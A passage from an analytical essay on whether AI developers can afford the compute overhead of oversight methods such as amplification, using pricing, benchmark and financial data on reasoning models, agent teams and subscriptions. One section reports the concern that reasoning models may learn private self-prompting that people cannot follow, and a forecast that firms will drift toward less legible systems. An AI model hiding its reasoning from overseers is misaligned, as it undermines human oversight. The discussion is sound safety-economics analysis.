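The usual definition of an alignment tax hardly allows for this possibility. LessWrong's reference page *Alignment Tax* describes a best case in which alignment sacrifices no performance and a worst case in which it sacrifices all of it, and places the likely outcome between them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) raises the possibility that alignment could instead improve performance. That is close to Brady's idea, but either a negative tax or a windfall can occur without the other. A method that makes a model better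 brings its developer little profit if every rival copies it within a month. A safety feature that leaves performance unchanged could still be a windfall if it wins contracts with hospitals.

Brady also argues that governments and the public can change which measures are profitable. Regulation can make unsafe approaches more expensive, and a good reputation can attract customers and staff. He points to Volvo, which spent decades building a brand around the safety of its cars, but doubts that the public knows enough about AI for an AI company to do the same yet. On this account, the missing payoff could appear even if amplification's compute cost stayed the same.

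### Spending a great deal on a few tasks

In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) makes the most direct recent argument that costly oversight is affordable. He argues that the standard objection, that a rival will undercut any lab that pays a large alignment tax, usually assumes the lab pays it on every action. If only 0.1% of actions receive treatment that costs 100 times as much, total cost is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original, an overhead of about 10%.

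This requires developers to know which tasks matter most. Gooen considers some cases fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models or migrating a major corporate database. Companies can also arrange their work so that the dangerous part is small, as they do when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests. He expects that customers today would use more robust agents for some of their most important work, even at 100 times the usual price. A developer could instead use the expensive agents to produce training signals, which is closer to amplification.

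His forecast of demand is plausible where the buyer bears the loss. Suppose a database migration costs $10 with an ordinary agent and $1,000 with the robust one, and the robust one lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point. The extra $990 is worth paying if a failure would cost the company more than $99,000, as it easily could for a large database. But suppose a failure would cost the buyer $50,000 and other people $5 million. The reduction in risk is then worth $500 to the buyer and $50,500 in total, so the buyer won't pay the extra $990 even though the total benefit is far larger.

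Gooen acknowledges that risk might be spread across too many tasks for the spending to be concentrated on a few. A commenter also asked what "top" tasks meant, and noted that developers already run classifiers on every prompt to detect dangerous use. Selecting the tasks would also add to the cost. A check that adds 5% to the cost of every action would raise the total increase from Gooen's 10% to about 15%.

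The cost may also fall. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, from January 2025, reported that running OpenAI's o3 at full effort on one puzzle from the ARC-AGI benchmark cost about $3,000, but that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3 after three years. A rival's costs would fall at the same rate, so the ratio between the two would stay the same.

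### A capability payoff without the overseer

Developers could adopt the amplify-and-distil loop to make models more capable. In his Forethought essay, Ord takes AlphaGo Zero as the precedent. The Go program searched through possible moves by calling its own network thousands of times per decision, then trained the network to predict what the search had found. After 40 days, the network was rated 3,055 on its own, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Ord suggests that a developer could treat a reasoning model's long run as the amplified system and train a new model to give the same answer without the hidden steps. He says it is far from clear that this would work for language models, because progress might stall early or each round might need a larger model.

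If the loop did work, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for it. Deep Cogito already gives one in *Cogito v1 Preview*, which calls the loop an alignment strategy but advertises it as a way to increase intelligence. A developer who wants only capability could use automatic scores wherever they exist, as in Go, and pay for the loop without the overseer who is supposed to keep it aligned.

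*o1 is a bad idea* argues on related grounds that reasoning models are not reassuring. The post says that o1's training rewards whatever pattern leads to better answers, which may include private forms of self-prompting that people can't follow. One commenter ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe: lightly trained models inside a large human-designed structure; models that reason at length, with measures to keep the reasoning faithful; the same models without those measures; and models that don't have to reason in text at all. The commenter thought the safer systems were less capable and predicted that companies would move down the list. If so, legible oversight has a negative payoff as well as a cost, and more spending on inference would make things worse.

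Another commenter hoped that faithful reasoning would bring enough short-term benefits to beat the alternatives, but granted that it could easily fail to. Both commenters were predicting what the market would reward, and total spending on inference can't show which of them was right.

### Other reasons for a refusal

Whatever customers would pay, developers may also refuse amplification because it doesn't work well enough yet, as Christiano granted in 2020. Even if some form of amplification is profitable, most developers might not use it because nobody has shown them that it is. Brady says companies optimise over the taxes and windfalls they know about, and that a company that finds a windfall has reason to keep it secret.

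In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, considers a developer who fully shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry because of a competitor. This developer buys whichever measures reduce risk most for their cost, even if no customer asks for them. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, anything that makes the developer more powerful also leads it to spend more on safety. Revenue from long reasoning could then help pay for amplification, although Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals.

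Other developers act under pressure from regulators, the public or their own staff. They choose measures that satisfy those groups, which may not be the measures that reduce risk most. Shlegeris expects the loss of usefulness to be important in what such a developer adopts, but possibly to explain less than half of the decision. It may matter more whether outsiders can easily understand and verify a measure. A developer could therefore reject amplification at a 10% cost and accept a more expensive measure that is easier to show to a regulator.

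### The strong and weak conclusions

Spending on reasoning models and agents can't show that overhead is no barrier to amplification, because customers get better results for that money. Showing this would require examples of developers with close rivals who carry a substantial overhead that brings no return, and who keep their position over several generations of models. It would also require measuring amplification's overhead on realistic tasks, since a developer who accepts 10% may well refuse 1,000%.

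The weak conclusion is that overhead is a barrier only where the return is below the cost. This fits Anthropic's condition for multi-agent systems, but supporting it would take evidence that adoption follows the return when the overhead stays about the same. For example, if a law firm and a casual user were both offered answers with a checkable breakdown at twice the price, and only the firm bought them, the difference in return would be a good explanation. Researchers would have to estimate the return beforehand, from the cost of errors or the time saved in checking, because inferring it from the purchase would make the conclusion true whatever happened.

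Cost here includes the sales a developer gives up when its chips are fully booked. Suppose amplified supervision uses $1 million of compute and brings in $2 million, but selling the same chip time to other customers would have earned $2.5 million. If the developer declines to run the supervision, that fits the weak conclusion, even though customers would pay twice what the compute costs.

The return can also come from someone other than the customer. An insurer might offer lower premiums, a regulator might require the supervision, or the developer might want it for its own sake. The weak conclusion allows for all of these, but the original argument doesn't, because its last step is an inference from a developer's refusal to what customers value.

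## How much extra compute current products use, and what it buys

Customers who pay for long reasoning or a team of agents usually get a better answer, but the improvement per dollar varies enormously. One setting adds ten points to a test score for about an extra dollar, while another adds half a point and more than doubles the bill. The claim that buyers already accept large multiples of compute depends on figures like these, which vary more than the claim implies.

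### Tokens, prices and compute

A token multiple compares how many tokens two methods read and write, a price multiple compares what the customer pays for each, and a compute multiple compares how much arithmetic the chips do. Amplification's overhead is a compute multiple, but developers seldom publish those, so most of the evidence comes from token and price multiples.

The three can differ widely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the company's flagship model at a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a Fast mode that runs up to twice as quickly for twice the price. A customer who switches to Fast mode has a price multiple of 2 and a token multiple of 1.

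With agents, the price multiple is often smaller than the token multiple, because an agent rereads much of the same material at every step and developers charge less for text their systems have recently processed. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, OpenAI (2026) charges $2 per million tokens of new input, $10 for output and only $0.10 for stored input. Suppose a chat uses 1,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output, and a team of agents uses 15 times as many tokens, with 24,000 stored, 3,000 new and 3,000 of output. The chat costs 1.2 cents and the team costs 3.8 cents, ignoring the charge for storing text, so the price multiple is 3.2.

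The compute multiple could also differ, because a smaller helper model does less arithmetic per token than the lead model, and a very long context requires more arithmetic per token than a short one.

### Long reasoning

Developers charge for every token a model uses while it reasons, and most now let customers choose a level of "reasoning effort". At a higher level the model tends to work longer, but a hard question still uses more tokens than an easy one at the same level.

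The clearest public figures on effort come from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on puzzles. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 benchmarks gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule. The puzzles don't require specialist knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2.

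ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and prices per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at each level of effort:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 score | Price per task | ARC-AGI-2 score | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | no result | no result |

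On 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, medium effort costs $71 more than low effort and solves about nine more puzzles, or roughly $7.50 per extra solution. High effort costs another $35 and solves less than half a puzzle more, or about $85 per extra solution. The maximum-effort run on ARC-AGI-2 failed because of timeouts, but on ARC-AGI-1, going from high to maximum effort costs about $260 per extra solution. A customer who valued a solved puzzle at $20 would choose medium effort on both tests.

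Later models also gained little at the top of the range. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that maximum effort raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its ARC-AGI-1 score at 97.5%. Opus 5 solved some public puzzles at high effort that it missed at maximum effort.

A benchmark of long professional tasks, which is broader than the puzzles, gives a similar result. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers workflows in 55 fields, OpenAI reported a top score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort its lead was 11.4 points, so the higher setting added only 1.7. OpenAI estimated that medium effort also cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5. For a customer choosing between these options, the choice of model would affect the score far more than the effort setting.

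#### When more reasoning costs less

Extra reasoning can also reduce the total bill. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a model has to explore each game and work out its goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the price of a complete run at six levels of effort. On the standard test setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Maximum effort cost about 0.7 times as much as low effort and scored about 45 points higher.

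This is probably because a model that reasons more before each move makes fewer wasted moves, and every move uses tokens. The pattern isn't perfectly regular. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort, and that run was the most expensive of the six.

The setup made an even larger difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second setup used OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With these, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, and every run cost less than the cheapest run on the standard setup. On games that Astra solved under both setups at the same effort, the second setup used 49% fewer tokens in total.

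GPT-5.6 Sol benefited in the same way. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model scored roughly three times as high, with fewer output tokens, once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. A weak setup can therefore make a task seem to need a lot of compute, so a measured compute multiple may partly reflect poor engineering.

#### The range in late 2024

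Differences in compute were once far larger. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in two configurations. The smaller one made 6 attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. The larger one made 1,024 attempts, used 172 times as much compute and scored 87.5%. The gain was 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

This larger configuration cost about $3,000 a puzzle. By July 2026, Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 88.0% on the same benchmark for 67 cents a puzzle, about 4,500 times less. Anyone who paid for o3 at full effort was in effect buying a later model's performance a year and a half early. That can be worth a great deal at the frontier, as the struggle for a decisive lead in Kokotajlo's scenarios suggests, but few ordinary tasks would justify the expense.

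### Multi-sample inference

The o3 test combined long reasoning with multi-sample inference, and most of the extra compute went into repeated attempts. Such systems usually run their attempts in parallel, then reduce them to one answer by taking the most common one, having a model choose the best, or having a model merge the useful parts of several.

OpenAI sells this kind of product under the name Pro. It described GPT-5 Pro in 2025 as using parallel test-time compute, without giving the number of attempts. The best comparison of a Pro model with its standard version comes from a genomics benchmark of 129 tasks, on which a system passes only if it completes a whole analysis correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's genomics paper accidentally reveals a Pro lineup it hasn't announced yet* reports these pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.6:

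| Version | Luna (smallest) | Terra | Sol (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum effort | 16.5% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| Pro | 23.6% | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| Gain in points | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Sol used an average of about 33,200 tokens per task at maximum effort, but OpenAI gave no token figures for the Pro runs, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much extra compute the gains took. Sol's gain was also less than four tasks out of 129, which could easily be partly chance. Terra Pro almost matched standard Sol, so a customer could apparently get about the same result from a large model or from several runs of a smaller one, but we can't tell which takes less compute without the token figures.

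Other developers sell similar modes. When they launched in 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think generated many ideas in parallel and revised or combined them before answering, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had several agents work on one problem and compare their results. Both came with monthly subscriptions, at about $250 and $300 respectively. OpenAI also sells Pro mainly by subscription, and Digital Trends (2026) lists plans at $200 and $500 a month. A flat fee gives no price per answer, so these products are weak evidence of any particular compute multiple.

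#### Why the checker matters

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 20%, ten attempts contain a correct answer 89% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had had a 55.9% chance on every attempt, four attempts would have solved 96%. Evidently the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so more attempts helped little with the second group. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

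These scores count a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded. A customer doesn't have the answer key and needs the system to deliver the right attempt. Suppose a system keeps trying until an answer passes a checker, which accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers it delivers is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers, accuracy can't exceed 71% when p is 20%, or 9% on a harder question where p is 1%, however much compute the customer buys. The checker is much less useful on hard questions because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. To reach 90% accuracy on the harder question, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 900.

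Models can do some of the checking themselves. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers and verify each one. With enough samples, this simple method raised its scores above those of OpenAI's o1-preview on popular reasoning benchmarks. Larger pools of answers also made the verification more accurate, partly because disagreements between answers help to locate errors. But they found frontier models remarkably weak at verification without other answers to compare. More sampling therefore improves results only as far as the checking improves with it, and this is the difficulty with tasks that people can't judge.

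A system can partly check a proposed rule for an ARC puzzle by testing it on the worked examples. Refinement systems repeatedly propose, test and revise a rule in this way. Knoop (2025), in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, compared the best such system, which scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30 a task, with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20. The refinement system cost about 14 times as much and scored 16 points higher, though the two systems used different underlying models. Less than eight months later, Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 62% at $1.68 a task.

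### Multi-agent decomposition

The best-documented commercial example of multi-agent decomposition is Claude's research feature, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes.

A lead agent thinks through the user's question and writes a plan. It saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can take in at once), because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on its task.

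Each subagent has its own context window and searches the web or other sources, evaluates what it finds and runs further searches to fill the gaps. It returns only its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to read every page. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents. When the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent goes through the documents and attaches a source to each claim.

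Dividing work poorly among agents wastes compute. When an early lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic then added rules to the instructions for how much effort to spend on each kind of question. Under these rules, finding a simple fact uses one agent and 3–10 tool calls, a comparison uses two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each (20–60 in total), and complex research can use more than ten subagents.

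Anthropic's figures, that an agent uses 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system uses 15 times as many, are averages over use like this. A customer who already uses an agent would therefore use 3.75 times as many tokens, on average, after switching to a multi-agent system. The price could rise by much less. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, which cost a fifth as much per token. If the subagents used 80% of the tokens, the multi-agent system would cost only about 1.35 times as much as a single Opus agent.

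For that money, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative gain, so it could mean an improvement from 40% to 76%, but Anthropic doesn't publish the scores. The team did best on broad questions with many independent parts. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed.

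It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from teamwork and how much from using more tokens. Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. Each agent has its own context window, so a team can use more tokens than a single agent could.

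That reading is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens each system used in the 90.2% comparison. With a larger token budget, the single agent might have closed much of the gap. The choice of model also mattered more than the 80% figure implies, because upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. By September 2026, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic all scored about 90% on BrowseComp, so extra agents could add little there.

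Anthropic states its condition about the value of the task alongside these figures. It adds that teams of agents are a poor fit for work where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, which included most coding in 2025.

### Agent teams in 2026

Developers have since made this kind of decomposition a standard option. GPT-5.6 came with a new "ultra" setting that splits complex work among subagents. In an example from Arcade, a company that sells software for agents, one subagent gathers sources, another checks the mathematics, a third writes code and a fourth looks for mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol offers something similar through the API, where the model can delegate to subagents within a single request.

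GPT-6 Pro can now also use multiple agents to work on different parts of a task in parallel, after an October 2026 update described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users can follow the agents' progress and open each finished part to see what the agent did. The entry doesn't give the number of agents or the compute they use. Because "Pro" now uses a mixture of methods, figures for GPT-5.6 Pro may not apply to GPT-6 Pro.

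#### One agent or several on the same budget

A fair test of decomposition gives a single agent and a team the same number of tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using the same tools and matched token budgets.

The result depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. In web research, the best kind of team did only 9.2% better. On a planning task where each step changed which steps were possible next, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than the single agent. Messages between agents use up part of a fixed budget, and they help little when the team can't divide the work.

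Kim and colleagues also found diminishing or negative returns from coordination once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, a narrower range of tasks will justify the extra tokens a team uses as single agents improve. Those tasks would probably be harder, and amplification's supporters would want to use it on harder tasks.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites another case without a gain. In earlier tests on open conjectures about number sequences, an agent with subagents and persistent memory was no more accurate than a basic agent with minimal tools. Adamczewski and Bloom still gave their own agent both features, in case newer models could use them better.

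Taken with the 90.2% figure, these results suggest that splitting a task can improve performance more than the extra tokens alone would, but only when the parts are fairly independent. A general price multiple for multi-agent systems therefore means little, because the same setup can nearly double performance on one task and halve it on another.

### The Erdős runs

Some of the largest recorded spending on individual questions has been in mathematical research. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 of them, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line.

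In the official run, each model could try each problem once, spending at most $300 and working for no more than 72 hours. A fairly long answer of 10,000 output tokens costs 50 cents at GPT-6 Astra's standard price, so the full budget is about 600 times the price of such an answer. Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then ran further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts the model solved five problems:

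| Problem | Successful attempts | Price of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The successful attempts account for only $4,566 of this, or about 2%. The rest was spent on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Nobody knew in advance which problems Astra would solve, so the cost of a solution has to include the failures. That cost was about $10,000 per solved problem on the official run and about $44,000 over all attempts.

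Even the $20,000 figure understates the cost of the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its use at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, failed attempts cost $545–572 each. They corrected the scores by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at those prices, but the whole run must have cost about $37,000.

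The additional attempts showed that some problems needed a larger budget per attempt, since Astra's successes on problems 1, 548 and 571 all cost more than $300. Problems 548 and 571 also needed repeated attempts. If each attempt had about a one-in-three chance of success, a single one would usually have failed. But most of the 68 problems remained unsolved even with larger budgets and repeated attempts. All the attempts together cost about 11 times as much as the official run and solved three more problems.

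This spending was worthwhile because Lean checks proofs almost perfectly. In the formula for repeated attempts, f is close to zero, so even a model that fails 99 times in 100 can deliver a trustworthy answer. But checking a proof this way can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive results that the short proof could cite. Some of Astra's failures may have been correct ideas that it couldn't put into Lean within the budget.

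Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI has complained that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind such results. Without knowing the compute used and the number of failures, we can't tell from the later solutions whether OpenAI had a better model or used more compute on each problem.

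### Multiples, gains and prices compared

The price multiples below are ratios of published prices. Gains are in percentage points except where marked as relative.

| Comparison | Multiple | Gain | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, low to high effort, ARC-AGI-2 | Price: 1.6 | 9.9 points | $1.68 to $2.74 per task | ARC Prize |
| Opus 4.8, low to max effort, ARC-AGI-1 | Price: 3.5 | 4.5 points | $0.67 to $2.33 per task | ARC Prize |
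| GPT-6 Astra, low to max effort, ARC-AGI-3 standard setup | Price: 0.7 | 45.2 points | $38,166 to $26,098 per full run | ARC Prize |
| o3 preview, 6 to 1,024 attempts, ARC-AGI-1 (2024) | Compute: 172 | 11.8 points | About $3,000 per task at the top | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard to Pro, genomics | Not disclosed | 2.8 points | Not disclosed | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one to four attempts, SRE-Bench | Attempts: up to 4 | 12.8 points | Not given | OpenAI |
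| Opus 4.5 to best refinement system, ARC-AGI-2 | Price: 14 | 16.4 points | $2.20 to $30 per task | Knoop |
| Chat to single agent | Tokens: 4 | Not given | Not given | Anthropic |
| Chat to multi-agent system | Tokens: 15 | 90.2% relative to a single agent | Not given | Anthropic |
| Single agent to team on an equal budget | Tokens: 1 | From −70% to +80.9%, relative | Not given | Kim and colleagues |
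| GPT-6 Astra, official run to all attempts, Erdős problems | Price: 11 | 2 to 5 problems solved | About $20,000 to over $220,000 in total | Epoch AI |

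## Who pays for the extra compute, and where the paying stops

The prices in these comparisons are mostly list prices, which customers pay developers. A customer who replaces a chat with a team of agents uses about 15 times as many tokens, and the developer usually earns more. That sale isn't evidence that the developer would pay for the extra compute itself. Developers do pay for it when they sell flat-fee subscriptions and when they run models for their own training and research.

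Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of how these payers compare. The company published them in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the compute bill as follows, and the last two rows are the magazine's own estimates:

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
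|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure, total | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

### Customers who pay by the token

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Leike worried that a developer might be unable to afford a 10% overhead. If every customer request had needed 10% more compute and prices had stayed the same, Anthropic's serving costs would have risen by $238 million, or 1.5% of revenue. A year earlier, the same overhead would have taken 8.8% of revenue, most of the 12% the company had left after serving costs.

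This calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute at its average cost. The company says it has consistently had more demand than compute. On a fixed number of chips, 10% more compute per request means about 9% fewer requests, and up to $1.5 billion in lost revenue over the same six months. Anthropic could instead buy more capacity at short notice, but at a higher price. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of capacity secured on short-term commitments. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third. The cost of an overhead therefore depends more on the price of additional compute, which has lately been much higher than the average, than on the average price itself.

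Customers billed by use have kept spending more. The number of organisations paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within a year, and about 250 now pay at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

Some companies have also started to resist their AI bills. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described this pushback as a challenge for every AI lab, and Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reported that firms were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which talked to large companies at an industry conference, expected little effect on revenue. It estimated that customers above the 90th percentile bring in most of the revenue and were very unlikely to cut their spending before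 the end of the year. SemiAnalysis also estimated that even Meta, which was spending around $50,000 per employee per year at list prices, accounted for only 3–5% of Anthropic's business.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% from the first quarter to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026) reported the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to models that people disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI. We can't infer from the slowdown how much customers are willing to pay, because a customer who moves to a rival's agents may be paying for just as much compute as before.

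### Subscriptions and their limits

A subscriber pays a fixed fee, and the developer bears the cost of each further request until the subscriber reaches a limit. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought one of each OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran long coding tasks until it used up the weekly allowances. TechSpot reported that a $200 monthly plan gave access to up to $14,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's list prices and roughly $8,000 at Anthropic's. Many people had believed the figure was about $2,000.

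Few subscribers use their whole allowance, but those who do can take up a lot of capacity. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis's follow-up in October, estimates that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use over 40% of its inference compute. SemiAnalysis calls these numbers rough. It also sells the financial model behind them and a dashboard that tracks subscription limits, so it has an interest in persuading investors that the limits matter.

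List prices are far higher than what the tokens cost to produce. If the 10% and 40% shares apply to the first half of 2026, subscriptions brought in about $1.63 billion, more than the roughly $0.95 billion they cost to serve. Customers billed by use brought in $14.66 billion and cost $1.43 billion, or about 10 cents per dollar. If they paid list prices, $8,000 worth of tokens cost Anthropic about $780 to produce. A subscriber who exhausts a $200 plan would then cost the company nearly four times the fee, rather than 40 times, and lighter users would make up the difference. The estimate is crude, because large customers may get discounts and the two kinds of customer use different mixtures of tokens. But a $14,000 allowance clearly doesn't mean that OpenAI is willing to lose $13,800 on a customer.

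When chips are fully booked, most of the subsidy is probably revenue the developer gives up. Based on the same shares, the developer earns only a sixth as much per unit of compute from subscribers as from customers billed by use.

Developers accept this because subscriptions are a way to win customers, according to Megalaa and colleagues. They partly credit OpenAI's habit of resetting users' limits early for a surge in the use of Codex, its coding agent, and say this forced Anthropic to reverse planned cuts to its own subscriptions several times. Here competition made developers give each customer more compute because customers notice a usage limit immediately, whereas they would not notice whether a developer had used amplified supervision in training.

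#### The September cuts

In September 2026, OpenAI reduced the usage included in its $200 plan. The plan had allowed 20 times as much use of Codex and Work, OpenAI's app for office tasks, as the $20 Plus plan. Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* reports that OpenAI cut this to 10 times and lowered the limit on GPT-6 Pro from 200 messages a week to 100. A subscriber who used only GPT-6 Pro and always reached the limit had been paying about 23 cents a message and would now pay about 46. OpenAI let existing subscribers keep their old limits for a time and promised them a one-time credit.

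At the same event, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan, 25 times the price of Plus, with its highest allowance and a faster service. When OpenAI first offered a plan at ten times the usual price, Toby Ord had already told the podcast 80,000 Hours that everyone could no longer buy the same product, and that more use of inference would make access more unequal.

Announced limits don't fully show what subscribers get, because each plan works like a budget of credits and a developer can change how many credits a model uses without announcing it. Megalaa and colleagues found that by October Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's, although OpenAI's had been more generous in June. OpenAI's announced cut would have halved its June figure of $14,000 to $7,000, close to Anthropic's June figure, so the cut can't account for most of the reversal. The comparison also depends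 on the model and the type of work, so no single figure for the subsidy stays accurate for long.

### The developer's own research

Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its total. No customer pays for this compute directly. This budget would also have to cover amplification's training targets and evaluations, so it is the closest of the three to the cost in question.

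The company expects the spending to produce a better model. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI systems help build their successors, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That gives it a strong reason to spend on capability, but no direct reason to spend on supervision that leaves capability unchanged.

An overhead of 10% on this whole budget would have cost about $590 million over the six months and nearly doubled the company's operating loss of $693 million. The actual cost would be smaller because amplified evaluation applies only to reinforcement learning, but Anthropic doesn't disclose that share of the budget. Anthropic could afford this, since Mowshowitz puts its reserves at $131 billion. Deciding which experiments to give up would be harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs all its compute as one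 shared resource, so extra evaluation would leave less for experiments.

Subsidised subscriptions and internal research show that developers will bear a large cost before any revenue arrives. But they expect to recover the money through new customers or a more capable model, so neither is an example of a developer accepting a substantial overhead that brings no return.

### How long a high price lasts

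Customers may pay a high multiple only until a cheaper model can do the same work. OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol in the same month it began selling GPT-6 Astra, and says Sol performs nearly as well in areas such as coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. If that is true for a customer's task, the customer could switch from Astra to Sol and save 80% with little loss in performance.

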